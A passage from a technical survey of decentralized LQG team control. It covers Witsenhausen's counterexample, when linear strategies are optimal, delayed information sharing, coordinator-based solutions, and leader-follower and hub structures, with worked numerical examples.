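Certainty equivalence fails for agent 1. If both agents had full information, agent 1 would do nothing and leave agent 2 to cancel the whole state. Agent 1 does have full information, so certainty equivalence would have it do nothing here too, at a cost of 0.9615. Its only reason to act is agent 2's uncertainty. This is the dual effect from single-agent theory, except that one agent incurs the control cost of improving the estimate and the other uses it.

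### When the cost contains no product of the actions

Linear strategies can be optimal even when actions send signals. Bansal and Başar (1987) studied a family of two-agent problems in which the agents have the same information as in Witsenhausen's. According to Lu and Li's summary, linear strategies are optimal in these problems if the cost contains no product of the two actions. Witsenhausen's cost contains such a product, because expanding (x0 + u1 − u2)² gives the term −2u1u2.

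Suppose agent 2 has to estimate the original state x0 rather than x1, so the cost is the mean of k²u1² + (x0 − u2)². Shannon's theory of communication implies that no strategy can bring the mean squared error in x0 below σ²/(1 + P), where P is the mean square of x1. If agent 1's action has root mean square p, then P is at most (σ + p)². Amplifying the state to x1 = (1 + p/σ)x0 reaches both limits, so a linear strategy is optimal. With k = 0.2 and σ = 5, the best amplification factor is 1.37, which lowers the cost from 0.96 without amplification to 0.66.

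Agent 1 also signals here, by amplifying the state. In Witsenhausen's problem this would be counterproductive, because agent 2 has to remove x1 itself. A larger x1 leaves a larger error, which is penalized in addition to agent 1's effort.

### The exact boundary

Even with the product term, linear strategies are optimal for some values of k and σ. Wu and Verdú (2011) showed that they become optimal in the limit as σ tends to zero, but the exact range remained unknown until October 2026, when Lu and Li determined it. Define

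k_c(σ) = 0 if σ ≤ 1/2

k_c(σ) = (2 − q)√(1 − q²) if σ > 1/2,

where q is the only number between 0 and 1 that satisfies σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1.

If k is at least k_c(σ), the optimal pair is linear, and it is unique apart from changes on events of probability zero. Agent 1 sets x1 = αx0 and agent 2 multiplies y by α²σ²/(1 + α²σ²), where α is the only solution between 0 and 1 of

k²(1 − α) = α/(1 + α²σ²)².

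If k is below k_c(σ), every optimal strategy for agent 1 is nonlinear.

| σ | k_c(σ) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 1.98 |

The curve approaches 2 as σ grows. When the standard deviation of the state is at most half that of the noise, linear strategies are optimal for every positive k. The standard case, with k = 0.2, is far below the curve.

### Why linear strategies fail below the curve

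The proof that linear strategies fail below the curve depends on what happens at very large states. Under the linear pair, agent 2 multiplies y by a number slightly below 1. This is the best choice on average, but it leaves an error proportional to x1, so the squared error is large when x1 is huge. This error and agent 1's effort together add about k²(1 − α)x0² to the objective when x0 is large.

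The agents can change their strategies only for states beyond some large threshold T. Agent 1 moves all of them to a single point cT, with c slightly above 1. Agent 2 removes exactly cT whenever it sees an observation close to that point. Almost all the states beyond T are only just beyond it, so agent 1 pays about k²(c − 1)²T² for each. The agents save on these states if

c < 1 + √(1 − α).

There is a risk that agent 2 will mistake an ordinary state for the signal. Under the linear pair, y has variance 1 + α²σ². Observations near cT must be much rarer than states beyond T, which requires

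c > √(α² + 1/σ²).

If some c satisfies both inequalities, the change lowers the cost for a large enough T, so the linear pair was not optimal. With σ = 5, any c between 1.018 and 1.039 works when k = 1, but no c works when k = 2. If σ is at most 1/2, no c works, because 1/σ is then at least 2 and c would have to be both above and below 2.

Lu and Li extend this argument beyond linear strategies. They first prove that under any optimal strategy the ratio x1/x0 stays between two positive bounds as x0 grows. If the ratio converges, its limit must satisfy the same equation as the best linear gain α, and the argument about large states applies. Below the curve this gives a contradiction, so the ratio cannot converge.

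### Why nothing beats them above it

The other half of the proof rules out every nonlinear strategy. It uses a reformulation by Wu and Verdú, in which the designer chooses the distribution of x1 instead of a strategy. Agent 1's effort is then k² times the least mean square distance needed to turn the distribution of x0 into the chosen one. This minimum is the squared Wasserstein distance from optimal transport theory.

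Let v = α²σ² be the variance of x1 under the linear pair. Lu and Li compare any other distribution of x1 with the normal distribution of variance v and show that the difference in cost is exactly

(k² + 1/(1 + v)²)W² − I.

Here W² is the squared Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, and I is the mean squared difference between agent 2's conditional mean and the linear estimate vy/(1 + v). The first term is the penalty for departing from the normal distribution, and I is agent 2's gain from that departure.

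Since agent 2 sees x1 only through Gaussian noise, the noise blurs any unusual shape, which limits the gain. Lu and Li prove that I is at most

(1 + √(v/(1 + v)))² W²,

with strict inequality unless the two distributions are the same. Therefore, if k² + 1/(1 + v)² is at least (1 + √(v/(1 + v)))², every other distribution costs more. For the α of the linear pair, this condition is algebraically the same as the condition that no c satisfies both inequalities for large states. The two halves of the proof therefore meet exactly at k_c(σ), with no undecided region between them.

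### No tame formula for the optimum

Lu and Li also prove that below the curve no optimal strategy for agent 1 is "tame". A tame function is one definable in an o-minimal structure, where every definable set of real numbers is a finite collection of points and intervals. Polynomials, exponentials and staircases with finitely many steps are tame, as is any function built from them by finitely many ordinary operations. A sine wave over the whole real line is not tame, because it crosses zero infinitely often.

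A bounded tame function eventually rises or falls steadily to a limit. If agent 1's optimal strategy were tame, the ratio x1/x0 would therefore have a limit as x0 grows. But below the curve, the ratio keeps moving between a lower and a higher value no matter how large x0 becomes, so the strategy is not tame there.

Therefore no seven-step staircase, with or without slopes, can be exactly optimal. The same is true of any other tame family with finitely many parameters, such as neural networks of a fixed size with the usual activation functions. The theorem does not quantify how far the cost of such a strategy is above the optimum, and tame strategies may still come arbitrarily close to the optimal cost.

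### Numerical checks and conflicting results

Lu and Li tested the boundary by searching directly for better nonlinear strategies at 192 combinations of k and σ. The search used only the cost function and the Gaussian distributions, not the theorem. It improved on the best linear cost at 39 of the points below the boundary and at none of the 86 points above it.

The search found no better strategy at 67 points below the curve, where one exists by the theorem. Near the curve, the gains may come only from states too rare for any practical search to detect. The search was also not especially powerful: its best cost in the standard case was 0.17357, compared with the published 0.16692. The numerical evidence therefore mostly confirms that linear strategies are optimal above the curve, and the rest depends on the proof.

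This difficulty may explain why some earlier numerical results disagree with the theorem. Zhao and colleagues concluded from simulations that linear strategies are suboptimal for every k when σ² is 10 times the noise variance. Lu and Li's theorem implies that they are optimal for this σ² when k is at least 1.95. As k grows, all good strategies approach doing nothing and their costs become nearly equal, so small numerical errors could easily change their ranking.

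Telsang and colleagues solved their integral equations for k = 1 and σ = 1, obtained a linear pair with a cost of 0.4185, and wrongly placed this case in the region where linear strategies are optimal. At σ = 1, that region begins at k = 1.57, so some nonlinear strategy does better at k = 1, though perhaps not by a measurable amount. They also state that their equations have only one solution, but in the standard case all three person-by-person optimal linear pairs satisfy them.

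In *From optimal transport to optimal quantization* (2026), Zhu examined whether small changes to the linear solution can lower the cost. Lu and Li point out that even if none can, a very different strategy might still be better.

### Bounds on the optimal cost

Without an exact solution below the curve, a designer can still bound how far a known strategy is from the optimum. Grover, Park and Sahai (2010), in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, study a version in which the state is a list of m independent numbers and the cost is the average over the list, so that m = 1 is the original problem. In their strategies, agent 1 moves the list to the nearest point of a lattice, a regular grid in m dimensions. For m = 2 a hexagonal grid does better than a square one, because its points cover the plane more evenly for a given spacing. They compare the cost of such strategies with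 lower bounds on the cost of any strategy, and prove that the two are within a constant factor of each other for all values of k and σ.

For the original problem, they found numerically that the cost of lattice strategies is never more than 8 times their lower bound.

A simpler lower bound, valid for lists of any length, follows from Shannon's limit. In the standard case, let p be the root mean square of u1 and S agent 2's mean squared error. Agent 2's estimate of x1 is also an estimate of x0, with a root mean square error of at most p + √S. By Shannon's limit, this error is at least 5/√(1 + (5 + p)²), so S must be large when p is small. The lowest cost 0.04p² + S that this allows is about 0.0276, at p ≈ 0.82. The lowest known cost is about six times as high. The bound of Grover, Park and Sahai is at least as tight, because it also accounts for the length of the list.

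### Three agents in a row

Zhu and Başar extend the problem to a longer line of agents. Agent 1 sees x0 exactly. Each later agent sees a noisy version of the state that the previous agent left, but none of the earlier observations. The team tries to minimize the effort of every agent except the last, plus the square of the final state. An agent in the middle must interpret the signal it receives and send one to the next agent through its action.

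When all agents except the last are restricted to linear strategies, every state is normally distributed. The last agent's best strategy is then also linear, even though it may use any strategy. Earlier actions affect the later agents' problem only through the variance of the state, so the designer can find the best gains by working backwards, keeping track of only that variance.

In the three-agent problem, agent 1 sets u1 = −a x0, and agent 2 multiplies its observation by −b. With the standard values, unit noise at both observations and k = 0.2 for the first two agents, Zhu and Başar's search found three local minima.

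| Solution | a | b | Agent 1's effort | Agent 2's effort | Final error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.2416 | 0.1680 | 0.4915 | 0.9011 |
| Cancel | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9088 | 0.0001 | 0.0491 | 0.9581 |
| Defer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0024 | 0.0023 | 0.9533 | 0.9581 |

Agent 1 exerts nearly all the control effort in the cancel solution, and the last agent exerts nearly all of it in the defer solution. The relay solution divides the effort between the first two agents, and its cost is about 6% lower than that of either other solution.

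The relay solution has the lowest cost of the three only when the variance of x0 is between about 21.9 and 28.2. Below that range the cancel solution is best, and above it the defer solution is. The best gains jump at each of these two thresholds, so a designer who improves a strategy in small steps can end up at a local minimum that is not the global one. Adding a penalty on the squared state after agent 1's action, about 1% as large as the penalty on the final state, is also enough to make the relay solution no longer the best.

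Zhu and Başar prove that, for any number of agents, the best linear cost approaches the cost of leaving everything to the last agent as the variance of x0 grows. They note that a nonlinear strategy that costs less than the best linear one would prove linear signalling suboptimal for a longer line. Such a strategy is easy to find in the three-agent example. If agent 2 does nothing, agents 1 and 3 face Witsenhausen's original problem, and moving the state to ±5 costs 0.40, compared with 0.90 for the best linear strategy.

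## Agents that share their observations after a delay

In Witsenhausen's counterexample, agent 2 never learns what agent 1 saw. In many teams the data do arrive, but late. Under d-step delayed sharing, each agent sees its own observations at once and receives the other agents' observations and actions d steps later. At time t, an agent's data then fall into two parts:

- Common information: all the agents' observations and actions up to time t − d.
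- Private information: the agent's own observations from time t − d + 1 to t, and its own actions from time t − d + 1 to t − 1.

An agent's private information is just its newest observation if d = 1, and five observations and four actions if d = 5. The agents remember everything they receive, so the common information only grows.

The length of the delay determines whether the information structure is partially nested. An action at time t affects the state, and therefore the observations, at time t + 1. If the delay is one step, every agent knows by then what the acting agent knew at time t, so the information structure is partially nested and linear strategies are optimal. If the delay is two steps, the other agents observe the effect of an action one step before they receive the observations it was based on. The information structure is then nonclassical in general, and an agent can use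 its actions to signal its observations during that step.

### One step of delay

Sandell and Athans, and separately Kurtaran and Sivan, worked on the one-step-delay problem in 1974, and Yoshikawa followed in 1975. In *Decentralized Multicriteria Optimization of Linear Stochastic Systems*, Başar (1978) proved that, for any number of agents, the optimal strategies are unique and linear, with an added constant if the means are not zero.

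The solution follows from the way the cost splits for a single agent. Put all the agents' actions at time t into one vector u(t). The expected cost is then a part that no strategy can change, plus the sum over time of the mean of

(u(t) + K(t)x(t))ᵀS(t)(u(t) + K(t)x(t)),

where K(t) and S(t) come from the Riccati recursion for an agent who sees the state. Let x̂0(t) be the conditional mean of x(t) given the common information, and Σ(t) the covariance of its error. Since every agent knows all the past actions, x̂0(t) is an ordinary Kalman prediction, and Σ(t) is the same for all strategies.

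An action therefore cannot affect the accuracy of any later estimate. It does change the later state, but the minimum of each later term depends only on the later error covariance, so the team can minimise the terms one at a time.

Each term is a one-shot team problem with some common data and one private observation per agent. By Radner's theorem, the optimal action is

u_i(t) = −K_i(t) x̂0(t) − G_i(t)(y_i(t) − C_i x̂0(t)),

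where K_i(t) is agent i's row of K(t). The first term is the certainty-equivalent action based on the common estimate. The second responds to the agent's surprise, the difference between its newest observation and the value that the common information predicted. If each agent's action and observation are single numbers, the private gains solve

sum over j of s_ij G_j cov(i, j) = (sum over j of s_ij K_j) Σ C_iᵀ, for each agent i.

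Here s_ij are the entries of S(t), and cov(i, j) is the covariance of the surprises of agents i and j. This covariance equals C_i Σ C_jᵀ, plus the variance of v_i when i = j.

The Riccati recursion contains no noise variances, so the gain on the common estimate does not depend on the noise. The private gain does depend on it, because Σ and the sensor noise both appear in its equation. Two-way separation therefore holds for the common part of the strategy but fails for the private part.

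As a numerical example, let x(t+1) = x(t) + u1(t) + u2(t) + w(t) and y_i(t) = x(t) + v_i(t), with all cost weights and variances equal to 1. The agents act at times 0 and 1, and the final time is 2.

| | Time 0 | Time 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the common estimate | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| Private gain, sensor noise variance 1 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Private gain, sensor noise variance 3 | 0.125 | 0.148 |

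Noisier sensors lower the private gains but don't change the common gains. The private gain in the second row is the same at both times only by coincidence. The costs with noise variance 1 are as follows.

| Strategy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Agents ignore their private observations | 5.556 |
| Each agent applies the full-information gain to its own estimate | 4.402 |
| Optimal with one-step delayed sharing | 4.370 |
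| Optimal if the agents pool all data at once | 4.263 |

As in one-shot teams, certainty equivalence makes each agent respond too weakly to its private data, with private gains of 0.182 and 0.190 instead of 0.222.

Başar also showed that a team gains nothing by sharing past actions in addition to past observations, because the agents know one another's strategies and can compute the past actions from the shared observations. In games, sharing past actions can change the set of equilibria. In a two-step example where two players have different objectives, Başar found one equilibrium when they share only observations, and infinitely many when player 1 also sees player 2's past action.

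Bagchi and Başar used this fact about teams to solve a continuous-time version in 1980. Their agents act continuously but observe the state only at sampling times, and share each observation one sampling interval later. Bagchi and Başar first let the agents also see each other's past actions, which makes the problem easier, then showed that the agents can achieve the same cost without seeing those actions. Within each sampling interval, the solution has the same form as in their one-shot problem, with the common estimate in place of the prior mean.

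### Witsenhausen's conjecture

For longer delays, the common information still grows at every step, so an agent needs a way to summarise it. Witsenhausen asserted in 1971, without proof, that the agents can act optimally if they use the common information only to compute the conditional distribution of x(t − d + 1), the state that followed the last shared actions. His claim covered general systems as well as LQG ones.

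The idea is attractive because an agent can compute this distribution without knowing anyone's strategy, since all the actions before that state are common information. The state also contains everything about the past that affects how the system evolves afterwards.

In 1978 Varaiya and Walrand proved the conjecture for d = 1 and refuted it for longer delays. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (Malikopoulos, 2021) restates their counterexample with two agents, a delay of two steps and a horizon of three. The initial state has two Gaussian components with variance 1 and covariance 0.5.

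A smaller example shows why the conjecture fails. As before, x is normal with mean 0 and variance 1:

- At time 1, agent 1 sees y1 = x + v1 and agent 2 sees y2 = x + v2, with independent noises of variance 1. Neither agent observes anything later.
- At time 2, agent 2 chooses u2, knowing only y2.
- At time 3, agent 1 chooses u1. With a delay of two steps, y1 and y2 are now common information, but u2 is not.
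- The cost is the mean of (x + u2)² + (x + u2 + u1)².

The best choice for agent 2 is u2 = −y2/2, which cancels its estimate of x and leaves a mean square of 1/2. Agent 1 has received y2 and knows agent 2's strategy, so it can compute u2. It then cancels its estimate of what remains, which leaves a mean square of 1/3. The total cost is 0.833.

Under the conjecture, agent 1 would use y1 and y2 only through the conditional distribution of x, which is normal with mean (y1 + y2)/3 and variance 1/3. Consider two cases:

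| y1 | y2 | Conditional mean of x | Agent 2's action | Agent 1's best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The conditional distribution of x is the same in both cases, but agent 1 should push the state in opposite directions. If agent 1 must act on the distribution alone, the team's best strategy is u2 = −0.4y2 and u1 = −0.4 times the conditional mean, with a cost of 0.933.

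The distribution of the past state does not account for the actions the agents took based on data that were still private. These actions have already affected the state but are not yet common information. When d = 1, all past actions are common information, so the conjecture holds.

Kurtaran later proposed a different summary for longer delays. In *Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures* (2011), Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis consider Kurtaran's proof complete only for the last time step. They could neither finish the proof nor find a counterexample.

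### A coordinator who sees only the common information

Nayyar and colleagues found a correct summary 40 years after Witsenhausen's conjecture by treating the team as a single decision-maker. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information. At each step, the coordinator gives every agent a prescription, a function that maps the agent's private information to an action.

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) illustrates the idea with a one-shot team of two agents. Each agent sees one common bit and one private bit, and chooses one of two actions. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits, so each agent has 16 strategies and the team has 256 strategy pairs to compare.

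A coordinator who has seen the common bit only needs to decide how each agent should respond to its private bit. Each agent has four possible response rules, called prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs of prescriptions. The choice for one value of the common bit does not affect the choice for the other, so the coordinator compares 16 pairs for each value, 32 in all.

All the agents have the common information, so each can work out the coordinator's prescriptions for itself, and the team does not need an actual coordinator. Any strategies the agents could use correspond to some strategy of the coordinator with the same cost, and vice versa.

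In a problem with many steps, the coordinator is a single agent who remembers everything, so the theory of single-agent problems applies. The coordinator does not see the state or the agents' private information, but it can act optimally based on their joint conditional distribution, given the common information and its own past prescriptions. This distribution replaces the one in Witsenhausen's conjecture. In the small example, it covers agent 2's action, which is part of agent 2's private information at time 3.

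A drawback of the correct summary is that it depends on the strategies. The search is also harder than in a single-agent problem, because the coordinator must choose the best functions at every step, rather than the best actions. In the example with bits, each function is one of four. When observations are real numbers and the delay is d, each function takes up to d observations and d − 1 actions as arguments.

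Nayyar and colleagues also give a second summary, which keeps Witsenhausen's conditional distribution and adds the information it lacks about recent strategies. For each agent and each of the last d − 1 steps, the coordinator records the rule the agent used, with the data that have since become common filled in. In the small example, this record is the value of −y2/2. Strategies from before those d − 1 steps no longer matter, a property that Nayyar and colleagues call delayed separation. When d = 1, there is nothing to record, and the summary is the one Witsenhausen proposed.

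The method helps more when the agents have more common information. In Witsenhausen's counterexample they have none, so the coordinator would have to choose both agents' functions before any data arrive, and the problem would be no easier.

Malikopoulos makes a stronger claim. He derives a summary that does not depend on the strategies and a procedure that searches over actions instead of functions. He also says that each member's solution is the same as that of a manager whose summary uses all the agents' private data. If this means that the members do as well as the manager, it cannot be true in general. In the one-step example, a manager with all the data would reach a cost of 4.263, while the team can do no better than 4.370.

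### Linear strategies and fixed private gains

The coordinator's problem is much simpler if the agents use only linear strategies. Mahajan and Nayyar (2014), in *Sufficient statistics for linear control strategies in decentralized systems with partial history sharing*, write each agent's action as a linear function of the common information plus a set of private gains multiplied by the agent's private information.

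They then fix the private gains for all agents and times, and ask for the best common terms. Because the responses to private data are now fixed, the coordinator chooses numbers instead of functions. Those responses are linear in the state and the private data, so they become part of the system's dynamics. The cost remains quadratic, and the result is an ordinary single-agent LQG problem with an enlarged state, consisting of x(t) and the agents' private information. A Kalman filter gives the estimate of the enlarged state, and a Riccati equation gives the gains.

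This also yields a simple rule for the common terms. Split the action into its average given the common information and the private remainder. For fixed private gains, the common terms cannot change the size of the remainder or of the estimation error, so the best they can do is remove the rest of the cost. They do so by making

average of u(t) given the common information = −K(t) x̂0(t).

K(t) is again the full-information gain, regardless of the delay, the noise and the private gains, so certainty equivalence holds for the average action in every linear team of this kind.

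The difficulty is in choosing the private gains. They determine how the agents' recent, still unshared actions have moved the state, so the estimate x̂0(t) depends on them and two-way separation fails. Mahajan and Nayyar note that choosing the private gains may be a non-convex problem, and they do not solve it. They also do not show that linear strategies are optimal, and such strategies need not be optimal when the delay is two or more.

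Sharing with any finite delay guarantees a summary of fixed size. For example, a team might have two agents, a scalar state and a delay of five steps, with each agent observing one number and choosing one number at each step. The coordinator then needs estimates of 17 numbers, however long the team has been running: the state, and four past observations and four past actions of each agent. When agents never share their data, even the best linear strategies may have no summary of fixed size.

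Mahajan and Nayyar also rewrite the summary so that most of it does not depend on the strategies. The new summary consists of the conditional mean of x(t − d + 1), the last d − 1 steps of shared observations and actions, and the recent common terms. As before, the shared observations are the part that Witsenhausen's conjecture left out, and in the small example they include y2.

One can sometimes bound the loss from using linear strategies. A longer delay only takes information away from the agents, so the optimal cost with a one-step delay is a lower bound on the cost with any longer delay, even for nonlinear strategies. In the problem with actions at times 0 and 1, if the delay is increased to two steps, no data become common before the last action, and the information is nonclassical. The best linear strategies with the same gains for both agents have a cost of about 4.3709, and the lower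 bound is 4.3704, so nonlinear strategies could lower the cost by at most about 0.0005.

The two numbers are close partly because the horizon is short and the state does not grow by itself. When the state is unstable and the delay is long, the one-step problem is likely to give a much weaker bound.

### Data that travel as fast as their effects

A delay of two steps does not always make the information nonclassical. Feyzmahdavian, Gattami and Johansson (2012), in *Distributed Output-Feedback LQG Control with Delayed Information Sharing*, study three agents arranged in a ring, each with its own subsystem. Each subsystem influences the next subsystem in the ring after one step. Data travel around the ring at the same speed, so each agent receives one neighbour's observations after one step and everyone's after two.

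Each agent therefore receives the data behind an action no later than it feels the action's effect. The information structure is partially nested, and the optimal strategies are unique and linear.

The optimal strategies apply the standard full-information gain to the common estimate, which is based on data at least two steps old. Each agent adds two corrections, one for its newest observation and one for the previous step's observations that have reached it. Feyzmahdavian and colleagues compute the correction gains by convex programming, with entries forced to zero wherever an agent does not yet have the data. Their solution drops two assumptions of an earlier solution to the same three-agent problem, that agents see their states exactly and that disturbances are independent across subsystems.

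### Improving the private gains step by step

If the effects of an agent's actions reach other agents before its data do, there is no general method for finding the best private gains. Telsang and colleagues still describe extending static team theory from one-step to longer delays as a challenge.

In *Policy Improvement From Private Information For Decentralized LQG Teams*, Nguyen and Malikopoulos (2026) consider delays of at least two steps and aim to minimise the long-run average cost. They start from a linear baseline strategy and improve only its private gains.

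The baseline result is by Xu, Zhang and Başar (2023), who characterised the optimal linear strategies for a finite-horizon problem. According to Nguyen and Malikopoulos, Riccati equations determine the gain on the common estimate in that result, but the full set of equations is intractable because some run forwards in time and others backwards. The private gains affect both kinds, so unlike in the single-agent case, one cannot solve them separately.

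Nguyen and Malikopoulos assume that the equations converge as the horizon grows, and they replace them with steady-state equations. Under these, the baseline's average action, given the common information, must equal the full-information gain applied to the common estimate.

They then add a correction to each agent's action. The correction multiplies the agent's last d surprises, the differences between its recent observations and their estimates from the common information, by a matrix of gains. Surprises average to zero given the common information, so the baseline condition continues to hold for any choice of these gains. Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

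1. Compute how the current strategies' errors affect the present cost and the later cost. Together these give, at each moment, a signal of how agent i's action should have been different.
2. Find the linear function of agent i's own surprises that best predicts this signal, by least squares. Its coefficients are the gradient of the cost with respect to the agent's private gains, up to a known scaling.
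3. Move every agent's private gains in the opposite direction.
4. Shorten the step until the cost falls by enough and the system remains stable.

The algorithm stops when the gradient is nearly zero, or when even a very short step doesn't bring enough improvement. A zero gradient means that no agent's surprises help predict a better action for that agent.

Their main example has a two-component state and a delay of five steps. Without control, the state grows by a factor of 1.4 per step in one direction and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 in another. Each agent observes one component with noise of variance 0.5, and disturbances of variance 4 affect both components at every step. The objective weights control effort at 0.04 and the state at 1.

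The algorithm cut the total cost by 28.2% relative to the baseline. No private gain can change the part of that cost due to the disturbances, so the percentage reduction in the rest was larger. Nguyen and Malikopoulos also apply the method to a three-agent version with a three-component state.

The result shows that private information is very valuable in this example and that the baseline used it poorly, even though the baseline came from equations for an optimal strategy. The improved strategy may still not be optimal, because the cost may have several local minima in the private gains and the algorithm can stop at any of them. Nguyen and Malikopoulos acknowledge that their method cannot find improvements that require several agents to change their strategies together. Witsenhausen's counterexample has a pair of linear strategies that neither agent can improve alone but that performs worse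 than doing nothing.

Limiting the changes to the private gains does not rule out better linear common terms, because for any private gains the best ones already satisfy the baseline condition. But a nonlinear strategy may outperform the best linear one, because the information is nonclassical. Solving the same example with a one-step delay would give a lower bound on the cost of any strategy. Nguyen and Malikopoulos compare their result only with the baseline, so how far it is from the optimum remains unknown.

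## Agents linked in a chain or around a hub

In a leader-follower pattern, the leader influences the follower but not the reverse, and the follower sees everything the leader sees. Some of the follower's observations never reach the leader, whereas under delayed sharing every observation eventually reaches every agent. The leader-follower pattern is still easier to solve than sharing with a long delay. The follower's actions cannot affect the leader's data, so the information is partially nested and linear strategies are optimal under Gaussian noise. The data also have a fixed-size summary, which Ho and Chu's theorem does not provide.

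### A leader and a follower

The leader has a state x1 and the follower a state x2, with

x1(t+1) = A11 x1(t) + B11 u1(t) + w1(t)

x2(t+1) = A21 x1(t) + A22 x2(t) + B21 u1(t) + B22 u2(t) + w2(t).

The leader sees x1 exactly and never sees x2 or u2. The follower sees both states and both actions. The cost is quadratic and may link the two agents in any way. The initial states and the disturbances are independent.

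Swigart, in *Synthesis of Decentralized Control Systems*, describes the situation before 2010: the problem was convex but infinite-dimensional, so designers worked with finite approximations that hid the structure of the answer. Swigart and Lall then derived an explicit solution. Let x̂ be the estimate of both states from the leader's data, which the follower can also compute. Then

u1 = −K1 x̂

u2 = −K2 x̂ − L(x2 − x̂2),

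where K1 and K2 are the two agents' rows of the full-information gain, and L is the gain the follower would use if it had its own state to control and no leader. Two ordinary Riccati recursions give them, a global one for the whole system and a local one for the follower's part.

The rule follows from splitting the state according to which agent's disturbances caused it. Both agents can work out w1 from the leader's state and actions, so both know how the leader's disturbances have affected the system. They control that part as one agent, with the global gain. The follower's disturbances affect only x2, and only the follower knows them. Their contribution is x2 − x̂2, which the follower controls alone with the local gain. The two parts are independent with mean zero, so the average cost has no cross terms between them and each can be optimised separately.

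For a scalar example, let the leader's action push both states:

x1(t+1) = x1(t) + u1(t) + w1(t)

x2(t+1) = x2(t) + u1(t) + u2(t) + w2(t).

All variances and cost weights are 1, the initial means are 0, and the agents act at times 0 and 1. Each action is the sum of the quantities below, multiplied by minus the gain.

| Gain | Time 0 | Time 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, on x1 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Leader, on x̂2 | 0.167 | 0.200 |
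| Follower, on x1 | −0.333 | −0.200 |
| Follower, on x̂2 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Follower, on x2 − x̂2 | 0.600 | 0.500 |

The follower's gain on x1 is negative because the follower has to counteract the side effect of the leader's input. Its gain on x2 − x̂2 is higher than its gain on x̂2 because the leader helps only with x̂2, the part of x2 it can predict.

Suppose x1(0) = 6 and x2(0) = 2. The leader's estimate of x2 is 0, so it chooses −3. The follower chooses 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. If the leader's disturbance is 0 and the follower's is 1.2, the states become 3 and 1. The leader expects the follower to have chosen 2, so the leader's estimate of x2 is now −1. It therefore chooses −1.2 + 0.2 = −1. The follower's three terms, 0.6, 0.4 and −1, sum to 0, so it chooses 0. With full information, the leader would have chosen −1.4 and the follower 0.2.

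The leader therefore has to store a number, its running prediction of x2, whereas an agent who sees the whole state needs no memory.

| Strategy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Both agents see both states | 8.333 |
| Optimal | 8.533 |
| Full-information gains on each agent's own estimate | 8.583 |

The optimal cost is the sum of 4.433 for the part both agents know and 4.100 for the follower's private part, which is a scalar single-agent problem with a visible state.

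Certainty equivalence holds for the leader but not for the follower. The follower knows the whole state, so it has nothing to estimate, but the full-information rule is not its best rule because that rule assumes the leader also sees x2.

### Longer chains

Shah and Parrilo (2011), in *H_2-Optimal Decentralized Control over Posets*, solve the same problem for agents that form a partially ordered set, or poset. Each agent influences those below it and sees the states of those above it, as in a chain of command or a tree. Their solution needs a small number of independent standard Riccati equations, and the shape of the poset limits the memory each controller needs.

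The equations decouple because a disturbance that enters at one agent affects only that agent and those below it, and these same agents can infer the disturbance. Each source of disturbance therefore leads to a full-information problem for one part of the chain.

Consider a one-shot case with three agents. The total to cancel is a1 + a2 + a3, where the terms are independent with variance 1. Agent 1 knows a1, agent 2 knows a1 and a2, and agent 3 knows all three. The cost is the mean of (a1 + a2 + a3 + u1 + u2 + u3)² plus the three squared actions. Three agents share the work of cancelling a1, and each takes a quarter of it. Two agents share a2 and take a third each, and agent 3 cancels half of a3 by itself:

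u1 = −a1/4

u2 = −a1/4 − a2/3

u3 = −a1/4 − a2/3 − a3/2.

The cost is 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2, or about 1.083, compared with 0.75 if all three agents knew everything. *Optimal Controller Synthesis for Decentralized Systems over Graphs via Spectral Factorization* (Swigart and Lall, 2014) also gives explicit solutions for systems on graphs, including how much memory the optimal controllers need.

### A hub with many agents around it

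These results assume that agents see states exactly. *Decentralized linear quadratic systems with major and minor agents and non-Gaussian noise* (Afshari and Mahajan, 2020) relaxes this assumption for the minor agents. In its model, one major agent, the hub, influences any number of minor agents, which influence neither the hub nor each other. Every agent sees the hub's state exactly, and each minor agent also has a noisy observation of its own state. The cost may couple all the agents. The noises must be independent with finite variance, but they need not be Gaussian.

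The optimal strategies have the same form as before. The hub chooses −K0 x̂, where x̂ is its estimate of the whole system. Minor agent i chooses

u_i = −K_i x̂ − L_i(x̂_i′ − x̂_i),

where x̂_i′ is agent i's own estimate of its state and x̂_i is the hub's estimate of it.

Ho and Chu's theorem does not apply without Gaussian noise, so Afshari and Mahajan use a direct argument:

1. All agents have the hub's data. Split every action into its average given those data, called the common part, and a remainder, called the local part. The hub's local part is zero.
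2. Split the state in the same way, into a part that the common actions drive, a part that the local actions drive, and a part that only the noise drives. No strategy can change the last part. As in Ho and Chu's proof, each agent can subtract the effects of actions from its data.
3. Given the hub's data, the states and actions of different minor agents are independent, because the hub is the only link between them. The local parts also average to zero given those data. Every product of two agents' local parts, or of a local and a common part, therefore vanishes from the average cost.
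4. What remains is one problem for the whole system, which involves only the common actions, and one problem for each minor agent, which involves only its own local actions and its own cost weights. Some terms are left over that no strategy affects.
5. Complete the square in each problem, using the global Riccati recursion for the first and a local one for each of the others.
6. Replace the states in the squares with estimates. As in the single-agent problem, the estimation errors only add a fixed amount to the cost. Every remaining square is zero under the strategies above, and no strategy can do better.

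The result relies mainly on step 3. Suppose two minor agents act once to minimize the expected value of (x1 + x2 + u1 + u2)² + u1² + u2², and each sees its own state exactly. Each agent cancels one third of the hub's estimate of x1 + x2, plus half of the difference between its own state and the hub's estimate of that state. These differences are independent, so neither agent can predict how the other will respond to its own difference, and the coupling in the cost does not affect the local gain.

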